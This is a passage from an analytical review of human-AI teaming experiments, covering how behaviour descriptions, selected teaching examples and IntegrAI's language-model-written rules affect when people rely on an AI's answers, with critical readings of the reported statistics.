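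The last column is the important one. The significant overall gains are over having no AI, and workers with descriptions also had the AI's answers. Still, Cabrera and colleagues conclude in their abstract that telling people about an AI's behaviour can significantly improve their decisions with it. They hypothesised that descriptions would beat both of the other conditions, and they describe this hypothesis as partially supported.

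The descriptions may have helped even though their effect beyond that of the AI's answers was not significant. On the reviews, workers who had descriptions scored about 14 points higher than workers with no AI, going by the middle of the interval. Workers who had only the AI's answers scored somewhere in between and did not differ significantly from either group. With groups of this size, a difference had to be roughly eight points to reach significance, so the two differences that make up the 14 points must each be between about six and eight. The descriptions therefore seem to have added about as much as the AI's answers did, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that was due to chance.

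The bird result is less certain because its interval extends to zero. Cabrera and colleagues also report complementarity on the bird task, but they give no significance test against the AI's accuracy. The AI was only 73.3% accurate because they had drawn a third of the cases from its weak subgroups. A team would have found it much harder to beat the 90% accurate system that workers had read about.

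On the satellite images, workers without AI were already right about 90% of the time, or on 27 of 30. By the formula above, someone with that accuracy who used the AI perfectly would have scored 19 + 9 = 28, so the AI could add at most one correct answer, with or without descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues also think these workers could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

### Where the gains came from

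Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to help on the cases the descriptions covered. To check, they repeated the analysis for the 20 ordinary cases and for each weak subgroup. In five of the six weak subgroups, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

The exception was the woodpeckers (F(2, 65) = 6.81, p = 0.002), where the AI was wrong on four pictures out of five. Workers who saw only its answers did significantly worse than both workers without AI and workers with descriptions. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a description improves on an AI's answer alone. The result is unlikely to be a fluke of testing many subgroups, because 0.002 is well below the usual threshold of 0.05 even after dividing that threshold by the nine subgroup tests. But it comes from only five pictures per person, or fewer than 120 judgements in each condition.

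People could tell the two woodpeckers apart on their own. The AI's wrong answers misled them, and the description corrected this, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate than workers who had never seen the AI's answer. A developer could perhaps have achieved the same result by hiding the AI's answer whenever it was one of the two woodpeckers.

Cabrera and colleagues don't explain why the descriptions helped with the woodpeckers and not the wrens, but their general interpretation is that a description helps when people would otherwise miss a failure and can correct it once they know about it. The woodpeckers meet both conditions. The wrens may be harder to tell apart, and the AI was wrong on only three of the five, which leaves less to correct. The glaciers and golf courses don't meet the first condition, because people seem to have noticed those errors without a description.

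On the 20 ordinary cases, workers with AI did better than workers without it in all three tasks, whether or not they had descriptions.

| Task | Difference among conditions on the 20 ordinary cases | AI alone compared with no AI | AI and descriptions compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | F(2, 64) = 11.82, p < 0.001 | Higher by 3 to 24 points | Higher by 10 to 31 points |
| Satellite images | F(2, 67) = 5.34, p = 0.007 | Higher by 0 to 9 points | Higher by 1 to 10 points |
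| Birds | F(2, 65) = 12.22, p < 0.001 | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Cabrera and colleagues' most surprising conclusion from this is that describing the weak cases led people to rely more on the AI for the others. They call this the more consistent of the two effects. They attribute it to the AI looking more dependable elsewhere when its common errors are confined to a few marked groups. That is plausible, and workers would have been right to rely more on the unmarked answers. They had read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 95% of the unmarked cases.

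But the evidence for it is thin. The difference between descriptions and AI alone on ordinary cases was not significant in any task. On the reviews, the midpoints of the two intervals are 13.5 and 20.5 points, which puts workers with descriptions about seven points ahead of workers with AI alone. If the interval around that difference were as wide as the other two, it would run from about −3 to 17 points. On the satellite images, the gap is one point. This experiment doesn't establish the effect, but the averages pointed the same way in every task, so a larger experiment is worth running.

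### Why workers fell short of the AI on reviews

The review results are also puzzling, because workers with descriptions scored about 70%, or 21 of 30. They would have got 22 by accepting every answer and 26 by acting on the descriptions.

The subgroup figures show roughly where workers with descriptions lost points. They got about 4.2 more cases right out of 30 than workers without AI, and nearly all of that lead, 4.1 cases, came from the 20 ordinary reviews. If workers without AI scored about 56% on every kind of review, workers with descriptions got about 15 of the 20 ordinary reviews right and between five and six of the ten marked ones. They beat the AI on the marked reviews, where it got three right, but would have got seven by reversing its answers. They lost almost four cases on the ordinary reviews by overruling an AI that was wrong once in 20.

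So the larger loss came from rejecting good answers that carried no warning. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) found the same reluctance with the same collection of hotel reviews, using a real classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, who labelled 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for right answers. Workers scored 51.1% alone, those who saw the classifier's answers scored 61.9%, and those who were also told its accuracy scored 74.6%. Even the last group would have gained more than 12 points by copying the classifier's answers.

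A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps explain why it is so easy to fall short. It treats a person as forming an opinion and then deciding whether to accept advice that contradicts it. Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. Let u be the share of right advice that the person accepts after being wrong, and v the share of wrong advice that the person accepts after being right. Then

team accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − v) + (1 − h)au.

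The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's answer, and where the person rightly accepts it. Someone who accepts every AI answer has u = v = 1 and scores a. A person scores higher than a only if they gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice, which means h(1 − a)(1 − v) must be greater than (1 − h)a(1 − u).

With h = 56% and a = 73.3%, as in the review task, the person has to reject wrong advice more than twice as often as right advice just to match the AI. On the unmarked reviews, where a was 95%, the person would have to reject wrong advice about 15 times as often. The formula holds only if the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, which may not be exactly true. But people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can hardly be that selective about the AI's answers. Lai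 and Tan found that workers followed right answers more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed the classifier's answers, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

Confidence also matters. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted it. Overconfidence is probably not the full explanation for reviews, though, because about 40% of the workers in Lai and Tan's study underestimated their own score and only about 18% overestimated it.

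The smaller loss, on the marked reviews, came from workers not reversing the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these descriptions were not actionable enough, and that workers didn't know whether to override an answer they knew was probably wrong. When there are only two options, "20% accurate" implies that the opposite answer is probably right. But workers have to make that inference themselves, and acting on it can mean giving up their own opinion because an unreliable AI shares it. The woodpecker description was easier to use because it named the two birds the AI confused.

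People seldom treat an AI's answer as evidence for the opposite. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. In 98.1% of about 60,000 pairs of estimates, people moved towards the recommendation or stayed where they were. The AI had no marked weak spots, so the result shows a habit but doesn't show that people are unable to reverse an AI's answer.

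*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. Students discussed two-option science and logic questions with a chatbot. For some students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the right answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, which they were unsure about, 61% still switched to the chatbot's answer, compared with 89% of students who had received no feedback. However, a chatbot that argues for its answer is more persuasive than a bare label. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint and chose a question that students had answered correctly and confidently, only 6% switched after four wrong hints with feedback. Workers judging hotel reviews also saw bare labels, but they were much less confident in their own judgments.

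The percentages may also have been hard to use. Lai and Tan told some workers, falsely, that their classifier was 50% accurate, and these workers followed it more than workers who had read no figure. When the message added that this meant 5 right answers out of 10, the effect disappeared. "Wrong on four out of five reviews like this one" might work better than "20% accurate", but the descriptions in the 2023 experiment used only percentages.

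The experiment also gave workers no financial reason to take the extra step. Cabrera and colleagues defend the lack of a bonus by noting that their unaided workers scored 56% on the reviews, compared with 51% in the earlier study that paid one. But when people are close to chance on a task, trying harder may not raise their unaided score. Trying harder could still have helped them work out what a warning meant.

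### Learning and opinions of the AI

Cabrera and colleagues also looked at whether accuracy rose over the 30 cases. Among workers with descriptions, it rose by 0.62 percentage points per case on the reviews (p = 0.020) and 0.31 on the birds (p = 0.035), or about 18 points on the reviews and nine on the birds from the first case to the last. On the reviews, these workers started about as accurate as workers who had the AI alone and became more accurate than them later. On the birds, they were more accurate from the start, and both groups improved at a similar rate.

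These analyses were exploratory, and a significant rise in one group doesn't show that it learned faster than another. The paper mentions no feedback on the workers' answers, so it is also unclear what they learned from. They may have learned that the AI's unmarked answers were usually right, which would fit the late improvement on the reviews. Workers without descriptions noticed some patterns too. One wrote that the AI got the main kind of bird right but could miss the subtype, a pattern that applies to both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

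At the end, workers who had the AI rated its helpfulness, their trust in it and how likely they were to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues had expected descriptions to raise all three ratings, but found no significant difference in any rating for any task. Ratings were high in all three tasks, even for the satellite images, where workers did about as well without the AI.

A general question asked at the end may miss a change in how people see particular answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 British adults rate an AI's judgements of skin lesions. Some had first seen how blurring or rotating a picture could change the AI's output. They rated individual judgements differently from people who had seen no examples, but their scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were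 to begin with. The workers on the bird and review tasks could also have changed how they saw particular answers, but nobody asked them about single answers.

### How far the results reach

Cabrera and colleagues point out that their workers had little expertise in the tasks. A doctor or lawyer might notice more of an AI's failures unprompted, or pay less attention to a description. The workers' answers also had no real consequences, and people may act more cautiously on a warning when a mistake would be serious. The experiment covered only classification tasks and one kind of description, which gave the AI's accuracy on a weak subgroup. The researchers suggest trying other kinds, such as descriptions of where a system is especially good, or ones that propose an alternative answer.

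Two features of the experiment probably made the descriptions more useful than they would be in ordinary work. Every description was true of the cases beside it, including the exact number of errors, which a developer working from earlier data can't guarantee. Each description also appeared when it applied, so workers didn't have to remember it or recognise the cases it covered, as they would after reading a list of weak spots before starting work.

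## Teaching by selected examples: the question-answering experiment

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions themselves and showed each one beside the cases it covered. Users could instead write their own after studying well-chosen examples of the system at work. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a method for choosing such examples and tested it with 150 crowd workers. Half of the 50 workers who learned from these examples wrote down the right lessons. The 50 as a group scored about the same as workers who received no teaching but could see the AI's answers.

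Workers in this experiment decided whether to defer, which means letting the AI answer for them. Deferring is a form of reliance, but the taught workers had to decide without seeing the AI's answer.

### A model of how the user learns

To choose examples that will teach someone, software needs an assumption about how that person learns. The one used here, from cognitive science, is that people seem to make complex decisions by remembering similar past situations (MIT News, *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*).

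In the model, the user starts with a prior rule, g₀, for when to defer. It might be "always answer myself" or "defer when I'm unsure". Each teaching example adds a memory, which consists of the example, the better choice on it (defer or don't) and a radius. The radius determines how similar a new case has to be for the memory to apply. Faced with a new case x, the user decides as follows:

decision on x = vote of the memories that apply to x, if there are any; otherwise g₀(x).

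If the memories that apply to x disagree, the ones closer to x get more weight. For example, a user who has seen the AI fail on a question about a genus of plants will answer the next botany question without the AI, but will use g₀ for a question about football.

The software needs its own way to measure similarity. It can use a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on related subjects, but people may see other similarities. The radius is even harder to determine because each user sets it privately. A user who sets it too small learns only that the AI is bad at one kind of flower, while one who sets it too large concludes that it is bad at science.

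### How the software chooses each example

Deferring to the AI on a question is the better choice if the AI is expected to do at least as well as the user would alone. Once every question in a dataset is labelled with the better choice, the software builds the teaching set one example at a time.

The algorithm starts with no examples. It pairs each question with every possible radius, using the similarities between that question and the other questions in the data as the radii. It then discards pairs whose neighbourhood is too mixed, meaning that less than a set share, α, of the questions inside the radius have the same better choice as the question at the centre. For each remaining pair, it calculates how many errors the model user would make on the whole dataset after learning that example. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors, assumes the model user has learned it, and searches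 again. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because each step takes the largest immediate gain.

Suppose a user never defers to the AI and gets half of 100 questions wrong. The AI is always right on 20 geography questions and 12 football questions, and always wrong on the rest. A geography example with a radius that covers all 20 geography questions would remove ten errors, while one with a smaller radius that covers 15 of them would remove seven or eight. A football example would remove six. The software picks the wider geography example first. The smaller one would then add nothing, so the software picks the football example next.

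An example showing that the AI is bad at chemistry would not help this user, who never defers to it on chemistry. The descriptions of glaciers and golf courses in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment probably helped little for the same reason.

### The guarantee

Taking the largest gain at each step can miss the best set, because the first pick may overlap with two others that would have covered more between them. But the software cannot check every possible set either, since the number of sets grows far too quickly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag proved that the greedy method still does reasonably well:

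L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best) + (1/e) × L(no teaching).

L is the model user's loss, which can be read as an error rate, and "best" means the best teaching set of the same size. The constant 1/e is about 0.368. If the user would make errors on 40% of cases without teaching and on 20% with the best set, the bound is 0.632 × 0.20 + 0.368 × 0.40 ≈ 0.27, so the greedy examples would reduce the error rate to about 27% or lower.

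The proof assumes that α = 1, so every question inside a radius has the same better choice as the question at its centre. Each lesson is then right wherever it applies, and another example can only add to the questions the user decides correctly. It adds less the more examples the user has already seen, because those examples already cover some of its neighbourhood. The bound follows from these diminishing returns. If the best set has m examples, at least one of them must close at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the chosen set and the best one at each step, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. With m = 9, at most (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, of the original gap is left after nine steps. If α is below 1, some lessons are wrong for part of their neighbourhood, and the guarantee may fail.

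The guarantee applies to the model user, who learns every radius exactly as intended. It also requires the software to have the user's prior rule and their accuracy on each kind of question. In simulations with 30 teaching examples, chosen by a version of the method without the consistency requirement, users fell 6.4 percentage points short of ideal decisions when the software had full information about them. The shortfall was 13.5 points when the software lacked their accuracy, and 15.1 when it had no information about them and they also learned the radii imprecisely. Users with no teaching fell 16.7 points short, so teaching lost almost all of its benefit in that last case. Lacking only the prior rule made little difference.

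Mozannar told MIT News that the method begins by learning a person's strengths and biases from past decisions made without AI. The experiment with crowd workers skipped this step, so the software chose examples without information about the workers' prior rules or skill. That probably mattered less than in the simulations, because the experiment's AI was either always right or always wrong on a topic, so whether to rely on it hardly depended on the person's skill.

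### From an example to a written lesson

The worker goes through four steps for each teaching example. First, the worker answers a question or lets the AI answer it. The worker then sees the right answer and the AI's answer, followed by information about the neighbourhood to help set the radius. Finally, the worker writes a sentence stating what the example shows about the AI.

In one example, the question was which of two plant genera described in a passage is native to more continents, and the AI got it wrong. The worker then saw two contrasting examples that marked where the neighbourhood ends. One was about citric acid and clementines, with a note that the AI is also wrong on questions at least this similar to the original. The other was about an aquifer in Nebraska, with a note that the AI is right on questions no more similar to the original than this one. The worker also saw the ten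 words most typical of the neighbourhood, such as "species", "shrubs" and "flowering". The lesson in this illustration is that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography.

That sentence is a behaviour description written by the user. It may have some advantages over a developer's, since users choose words they understand and have to think about the examples to find them. But its accuracy depends on how well the user guesses what the examples have in common.

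### The experiment

The questions came from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based question set that requires readers to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers kept only hard questions and removed one supporting sentence from each passage, never the one containing the answer. Some questions could then no longer be worked out from the text, so even good readers had a reason to use the AI.

The researchers first looked at a leading AI model for this task, but found only a few small regions where it tended to fail. So they simulated an AI instead. Software sorted the passages into 11 topics, and the simulated AI was randomly set to be either always right or always wrong on each one, so its errors depended only on the topic.

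The researchers randomly assigned 50 workers from Mechanical Turk to each of three groups. The first group learned from nine examples in the four steps above. The second group received simpler teaching based on LIME, a technique that highlights the words with the most influence on a model's output. These workers answered nine questions, saw the highlights and feedback, wrote a lesson for each, and then looked through nine more examples. They saw no contrasting examples and no list of typical words. The third group received no teaching.

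Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. Workers could select an answer in the passage or press a button to let the AI answer. In the taught groups, the AI's answer stayed hidden and the worker's own lessons appeared beside the passage. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before choosing. This makes the comparison demanding, but it means the groups differed both in teaching and in whether they saw the AI's answers. No group had neither teaching nor a view of the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show how much teaching helps by itself.

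### The scores

The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 combines the share of the worker's words that are in the right answer with the share of the right answer's words that the worker included. If the right answer is "Keith County", "Keith County Nebraska" scores 80 out of 100.

| Group | Overall F1 | F1 on deferred questions | F1 on self-answered questions | Share of questions deferred |
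|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples, AI's answer hidden | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 55.2% |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 48.9% |
| LIME-based teaching, AI's answer hidden | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 45.4% |

The overall scores of 58.2 and 57.6 each have a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.4 points, so they are indistinguishable. The teaching did not save time during the test either, since both groups took about 0.6 minutes per question. In MIT News, Mozannar interpreted the similar scores as a sign that people who had been taught could anticipate the AI's answers as well as if they had seen them.

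The results on the deferred questions are evidence against this interpretation. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so it would have scored 46.7 alone, and people who deferred at random would have scored about the same on the questions they deferred. The taught group scored 50.7 on theirs. From this score and the share of questions deferred, we can calculate that they let the AI answer about 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. For the untaught group, the figures are about 61% and 39%. Seeing the answer helped people avoid the AI's mistakes more than the lessons did.

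Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag emphasise the self-answered questions, on which the taught group did ten points better than the untaught one. They conclude that teaching helps people to recognise when not to defer. But only the untaught workers could base their use of the button on whether the AI agreed with them. The researchers suggest that some pressed it when the AI did agree, to avoid selecting the answer by hand. Suppose someone who has learned nothing about the AI can solve nine of the 15 questions, and presses the button for four of those nine because the AI agrees. They will score 100% on the deferred questions and about 45% on the rest. Some of the ten-point difference could therefore come from which questions people chose to answer themselves.

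The comparison with LIME-based teaching is fairer, because neither group saw the AI's answers. Overall, the group taught with selected examples did 5.3 points better, with an interval of roughly half a point to ten points. This is the best evidence that the selected examples taught people something useful, though the difference could also mean that the LIME-based teaching did some harm.

### Do the right lessons raise scores?

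The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew which topics it was good or bad at and therefore what each lesson should be. They read the lessons without looking at the workers' test scores. Of the 50 workers who saw the selected examples, 25 drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote about the type of question or answer, or made the lesson too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The researchers couldn't understand the lessons from the remaining 11, but these workers had done too well on the task for their lessons to be dismissed as spam.

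With LIME-based teaching, only 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons. The difference is statistically significant, and because participants were randomly assigned to a teaching method, it is good evidence that the new method helps more people draw the right lessons. We can't tell whether the choice of examples, the contrasts or the list of typical words caused the improvement.

Workers with the right lessons also scored higher on the test.

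| Teaching and lessons | Workers | Overall F1 | F1 on deferred questions | F1 on self-answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples, right lessons | 25 | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Selected examples, wrong lessons | 25 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| LIME-based, right lessons | 14 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| LIME-based, wrong lessons | 36 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 53.7 |

The overall nine-point gap with the selected examples is significant. In the paper, the researchers say only that accurate lessons "might predict" better performance. Mozannar went further in MIT News, saying that people who are taught effectively do better than if they had been given the answer. His comparison is between workers with accurate lessons, who scored 63, and the untaught group, which scored 57.

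The comparison is unsafe because it picks out participants by something measured after the treatment. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but this kind of selection undoes that likeness, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. One of their examples is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers compare only students who have little interest in politics afterwards. If the class works, those who took it and are still uninterested are the hardest to interest, while the uninterested students in the other group include some who would have become interested if they had taken it. The class could then appear to lower turnout. Montgomery and colleagues found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals.

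In this experiment, workers who read carefully would tend to write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. The untaught group included careful readers too, but they couldn't be identified because that group wrote no lessons. If half of all workers were careful and scored 63 whatever they were taught, and the other half scored 54, every group would average 58.5, but those who wrote the right lessons would still appear to have gained from them. The actual averages, 58.2 and 57.6, are close to this.

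The breakdown of the scores also suggests a difference in skill. Knowing which topics the AI gets right should mainly help people defer on the right questions. But workers with the right lessons scored only 3.4 points higher than the others on deferred questions, and 13.3 points higher on questions they answered themselves. If they had answered those questions no better than the others did, their overall score would have been about 57, so about six points of their nine-point overall lead came from their own answers. They were also faster, taking 0.54 minutes per question against 0.68. In the LIME-based group, workers with the right lessons also did better on questions they answered themselves, but they did worse on deferred ones.

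Learning the right lesson could still improve people's own answers indirectly. Someone who knows that the AI is good at geography can hand over the hard geography questions and keep the easy ones. That person should also score well on the deferred questions, but the actual score on those was 53.4, not much above the 46.7 expected from deferring at random. The right lessons may have helped a little, but most of the gap is probably due to differences between the people who wrote them and those who didn't. To find out, researchers would have to give the right lessons to randomly chosen users, or at least test everyone's reading before the teaching starts.

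### Ignoring one's own advice

Even the workers with the right lessons let the AI answer about 47% of the questions it would get wrong, and they themselves answered about 39% of the questions it would get right. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag infer that people often didn't follow their own lessons, and MIT News reported that this puzzled the researchers.

The workers with the right lessons scored 62.8, far below what an ideal user would have scored. An ideal user would have deferred on the seven questions the AI got right and scored 100 on them. If that user scored 60 on the other eight, about what the untaught workers scored on the questions they answered themselves, the average would be (7 × 100 + 8 × 60)/15, or about 79.

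Forgetting can't be the main reason, because the lessons were on the screen. But workers had to compare each passage with up to nine lessons and decide whether one applied. With 11 topics and nine examples, some questions may also have had no matching lesson. Neither difficulty arose in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, because the interface did the matching.

The wording of the lessons may also have played a part. "AI is bad at chemistry" doesn't specify how often the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong on every question in its weak topics, but a worker who took "bad" to mean right one time in three might reasonably have pressed the button when a passage made no sense. Pressing it also saved the effort of reading. A rule that included the rate, such as "wrong on all five chemistry questions we tried", would have made pressing the button harder to justify. Nobody has tested these explanations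 on this task. Still, the experiment shows that people can state a true description in their own words and act on it only some of the time, so r in the formula for the gain may stay well below 1 even when the description is right.

### Examples compared with stated rules

Half of the workers could not work out the rule from the examples, even though the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's errors followed topics exactly, and the typical words came close to naming the topic. Fewer workers would probably succeed with a real system, whose errors are messier. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) responded to this result by having a language model write the rule for the user.

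Differences in how people learn may explain part of the failure. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave people a series of learning tasks and found that some tend to extract a rule from examples while others tend to memorise the examples. The tendency carried over from task to task and was unrelated to working memory. In earlier research they describe, people learned to predict one number from another when the two were related by a V-shaped curve. Everyone could predict values within the range they had practised, but only some could extend the curve beyond it.

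Workers who wrote wrong lessons scored only 50.0 on deferred questions, so there is little sign that they had learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. The teaching method's model of the user allows for this kind of learning. It treats the user as someone who stores examples, who might defer well without being able to say why, and a wrong written lesson would then do no harm.

Herzog and Goldwater also point out that people can switch strategies, and that prompting people to compare examples helps them find the rule. The contrasting examples prompt this comparison, which may be one reason more workers found the right lessons with them than with LIME-based teaching.

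Stating the rule would spare users from having to find it themselves, but it would probably have raised scores only modestly in this experiment. If users who learned the right lessons scored higher only because of those lessons, and a stated rule worked as well as one users found themselves, giving everyone the rule would have raised the average from 58.2 to about 62.8. The gain would be smaller if those users scored higher mostly because they read more carefully.

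An earlier experiment compared stated rules with examples directly, although the rules were about the task and not about an AI's weak spots. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained people to spot fake hotel reviews. They randomly assigned 480 workers to written guidelines, one of three sets of ten examples, guidelines and examples together, or no training. One guideline was that genuine reviews are more specific about space, with words such as "small" and "bathroom". Everyone then judged 20 reviews without help. Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of training. Guidelines and randomly chosen examples both did significantly better than no training, but no kind of training did significantly better than another, even when the examples were carefully selected instead of random.

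The researchers had also interviewed 16 engineering students as they worked, and the difference was easier to see there. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and applied some of them. Of the 12 who had seen selected examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns. One had learned that "Chicago" and "my husband" suggest a fake review but could find no reason why. But four students found that there were too many guidelines to remember and wanted to look at them while judging the reviews.

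## Rules written by a language model and taught before use

Mozannar and colleagues developed IntegrAI so that users would not have to find the rules themselves. A language model writes the rules, and users learn them through short lessons with examples before they start work. The lessons raised accuracy by about five percentage points in a test with blurred photographs of roads but made no detectable difference in a test with exam questions.

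### Finding where people rely wrongly

IntegrAI starts from a record of how people use the AI without training. For the road photographs, 25 people judged whether each showed a traffic light, first alone and then with the AI's answer on the screen. They could press a button marked "Use AI Answer", and the researchers counted each press as reliance. This gave them records for 400 of about 7,000 photographs. For the rest, they trained a model on these records to predict how people would have answered and when they would have used the AI, so most of the human decisions behind the rules are estimates.

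The software then turns every photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, as the earlier method for choosing teaching examples did with passages of text. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in an embedding space, where photographs of highways at night end up close together. IntegrAI uses CLIP, a 2021 model that puts images and captions in the same space, because photographs close together there are more likely to share a description in words.

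A region consists of a centre, a radius around it and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer inside it. The software looks for the region with the largest gain, which is a sum over the cases i in the region:

G = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, rᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is the right answer, dᵢ is the decision people make now, and rᵢ is the decision they would make if they followed the recommendation. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so G is the number of errors that the recommendation would prevent.

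Suppose a region contains 50 photographs of highways at night. The AI is right on 20 of them, and people working alone are right on 35. People who always use the AI there make 30 errors, and they would make 15 if they ignored it, so the rule has a gain of 15. The formula from the first section gives the same figure, since 50 × 1 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 15. As with the earlier teaching examples, the rule has no gain for people who already ignore the AI there, but a tool that searches only for the AI's errors would still select the region.

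The software also limits the size of a region. Like the earlier method, it adds regions one at a time and can require the same choice to be better in a minimum share of a region's cases. A region can depend on both the photograph and the AI's answer, so the software could in principle find that people should distrust the AI on city streets only when the AI reports no traffic light.

### Putting a region into words

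A region is a set of coordinates, so it needs a description in words. IntegrAI gives the language model GPT-3.5 the captions of 15 random photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and prompts it for a short summary that separates the two groups. It then computes an embedding of the summary and looks for two counterexamples: the photograph outside the region that best fits the summary and the one inside that fits it worst. GPT-3.5 receives these two captions along with the earlier ones and writes a new summary.

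Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of highways at night with no cars. The first summary was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It did not mention the absence of cars because the captions listed only what was in each picture. The software then found a picture outside the region, of a city street at night with many cars, and one inside it, of a highway on a clear night. The second summary began with a "clear highway during the night" and contrasted it with busy city streets. After another round, it became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions". This describes the region more closely, though a reader could still apply it to a highway with a few cars.

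### Tests without users

Before teaching anyone, the researchers compared IntegrAI with three other ways of finding regions: Domino, which groups an AI's errors by similarity; k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters; and the 2021 method for choosing teaching examples. Each method found ten regions, and the researchers calculated how often someone following the resulting recommendations would be wrong on new cases.

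| Method | Traffic lights in road photographs | Exam questions | Sentiment of short texts | People in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Domino | 18.9% | 48.1% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| K-means | 19.0% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| 2021 example method | 18.9% | 46.1% | 20.0% | 23.8% |

IntegrAI was about one point better than the others on the road photographs and no better than the best of them on the exam questions and the short texts. Most of these tests used simulated people. On the road photographs, for example, the simulated person had an 80% chance of being right on each photograph, so was not especially good or bad at any kind. The researchers also dropped the requirement that the same choice be better for every case in a region. Dropping it makes a rule easier to find but harder to teach.

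Another test checked whether the software could recover regions that the researchers had planted, such as clear-weather photographs on which the AI did well. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on the exam questions, where each planted region was a subject, but only 0.06 on the road photographs. In a longer version of the paper by Mozannar and colleagues, with different planted regions, the scores were 0.17 and 0.02. The other methods also scored close to zero on the road photographs. A set of regions can evidently reduce errors a little without matching the real pattern behind those errors.

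The researchers tested the wording separately, on sets of photographs that all contained one object, such as an apple. The language model had to name the object from the captions, and its answers were scored out of 100 for similarity to the right word. IntegrAI scored 67 without counterexamples, 66 after five rounds of them and 68 after ten. An earlier tool, SEAL, scored 44. The standard errors were about three points, so the counterexamples had no measurable effect here, although they may matter more for regions that take a whole sentence to describe.

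### Ten lessons about traffic lights

The first user study had 50 people from Prolific in each of four groups, and everyone judged sets of 20 photographs. The researchers had blurred nearly all of the photographs to make the task hard. The AI was Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015, which was correct on about 78% of the blurred photographs. Users saw its answer, its confidence score and a box around any traffic light it had found.

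One group received IntegrAI's onboarding, a sequence of ten lessons. In each lesson, a user judged a photograph with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. The user then read that the photograph belonged to a larger region and saw the region's description, the recommendation, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of other examples. At the end, users repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

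A second group had simpler onboarding, with practice and feedback on photographs from regions found by Domino, but no descriptions, recommendations or galleries. A third group had no lessons, but whenever a photograph fell in one of IntegrAI's regions, the screen showed that region's description and recommendation beside the AI's answer. The comparison group had neither lessons nor recommendations, and judged one set of photographs alone and another with the AI. The group that took IntegrAI's lessons also judged two sets, one with recommendations on the screen and one without.

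| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per photograph | Corrected p, compared with AI's answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 | 0.455 |
| AI's answers only | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 | – |
| IntegrAI's lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 | 0.042 |
| Simpler practice | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 | 0.261 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 | 0.206 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 | 0.268 |

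The AI alone scored 79.0% on these photographs. People who had taken the lessons were faster than people who saw only the AI's answers, and scored 5.4 points higher, or about one more correct photograph in 20. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly two to nine points for this difference. People who had taken the lessons also scored 3.6 points higher than the AI and 4.1 points higher than people working alone. This suggests complementarity, though Mozannar and colleagues don't report a test of either difference.

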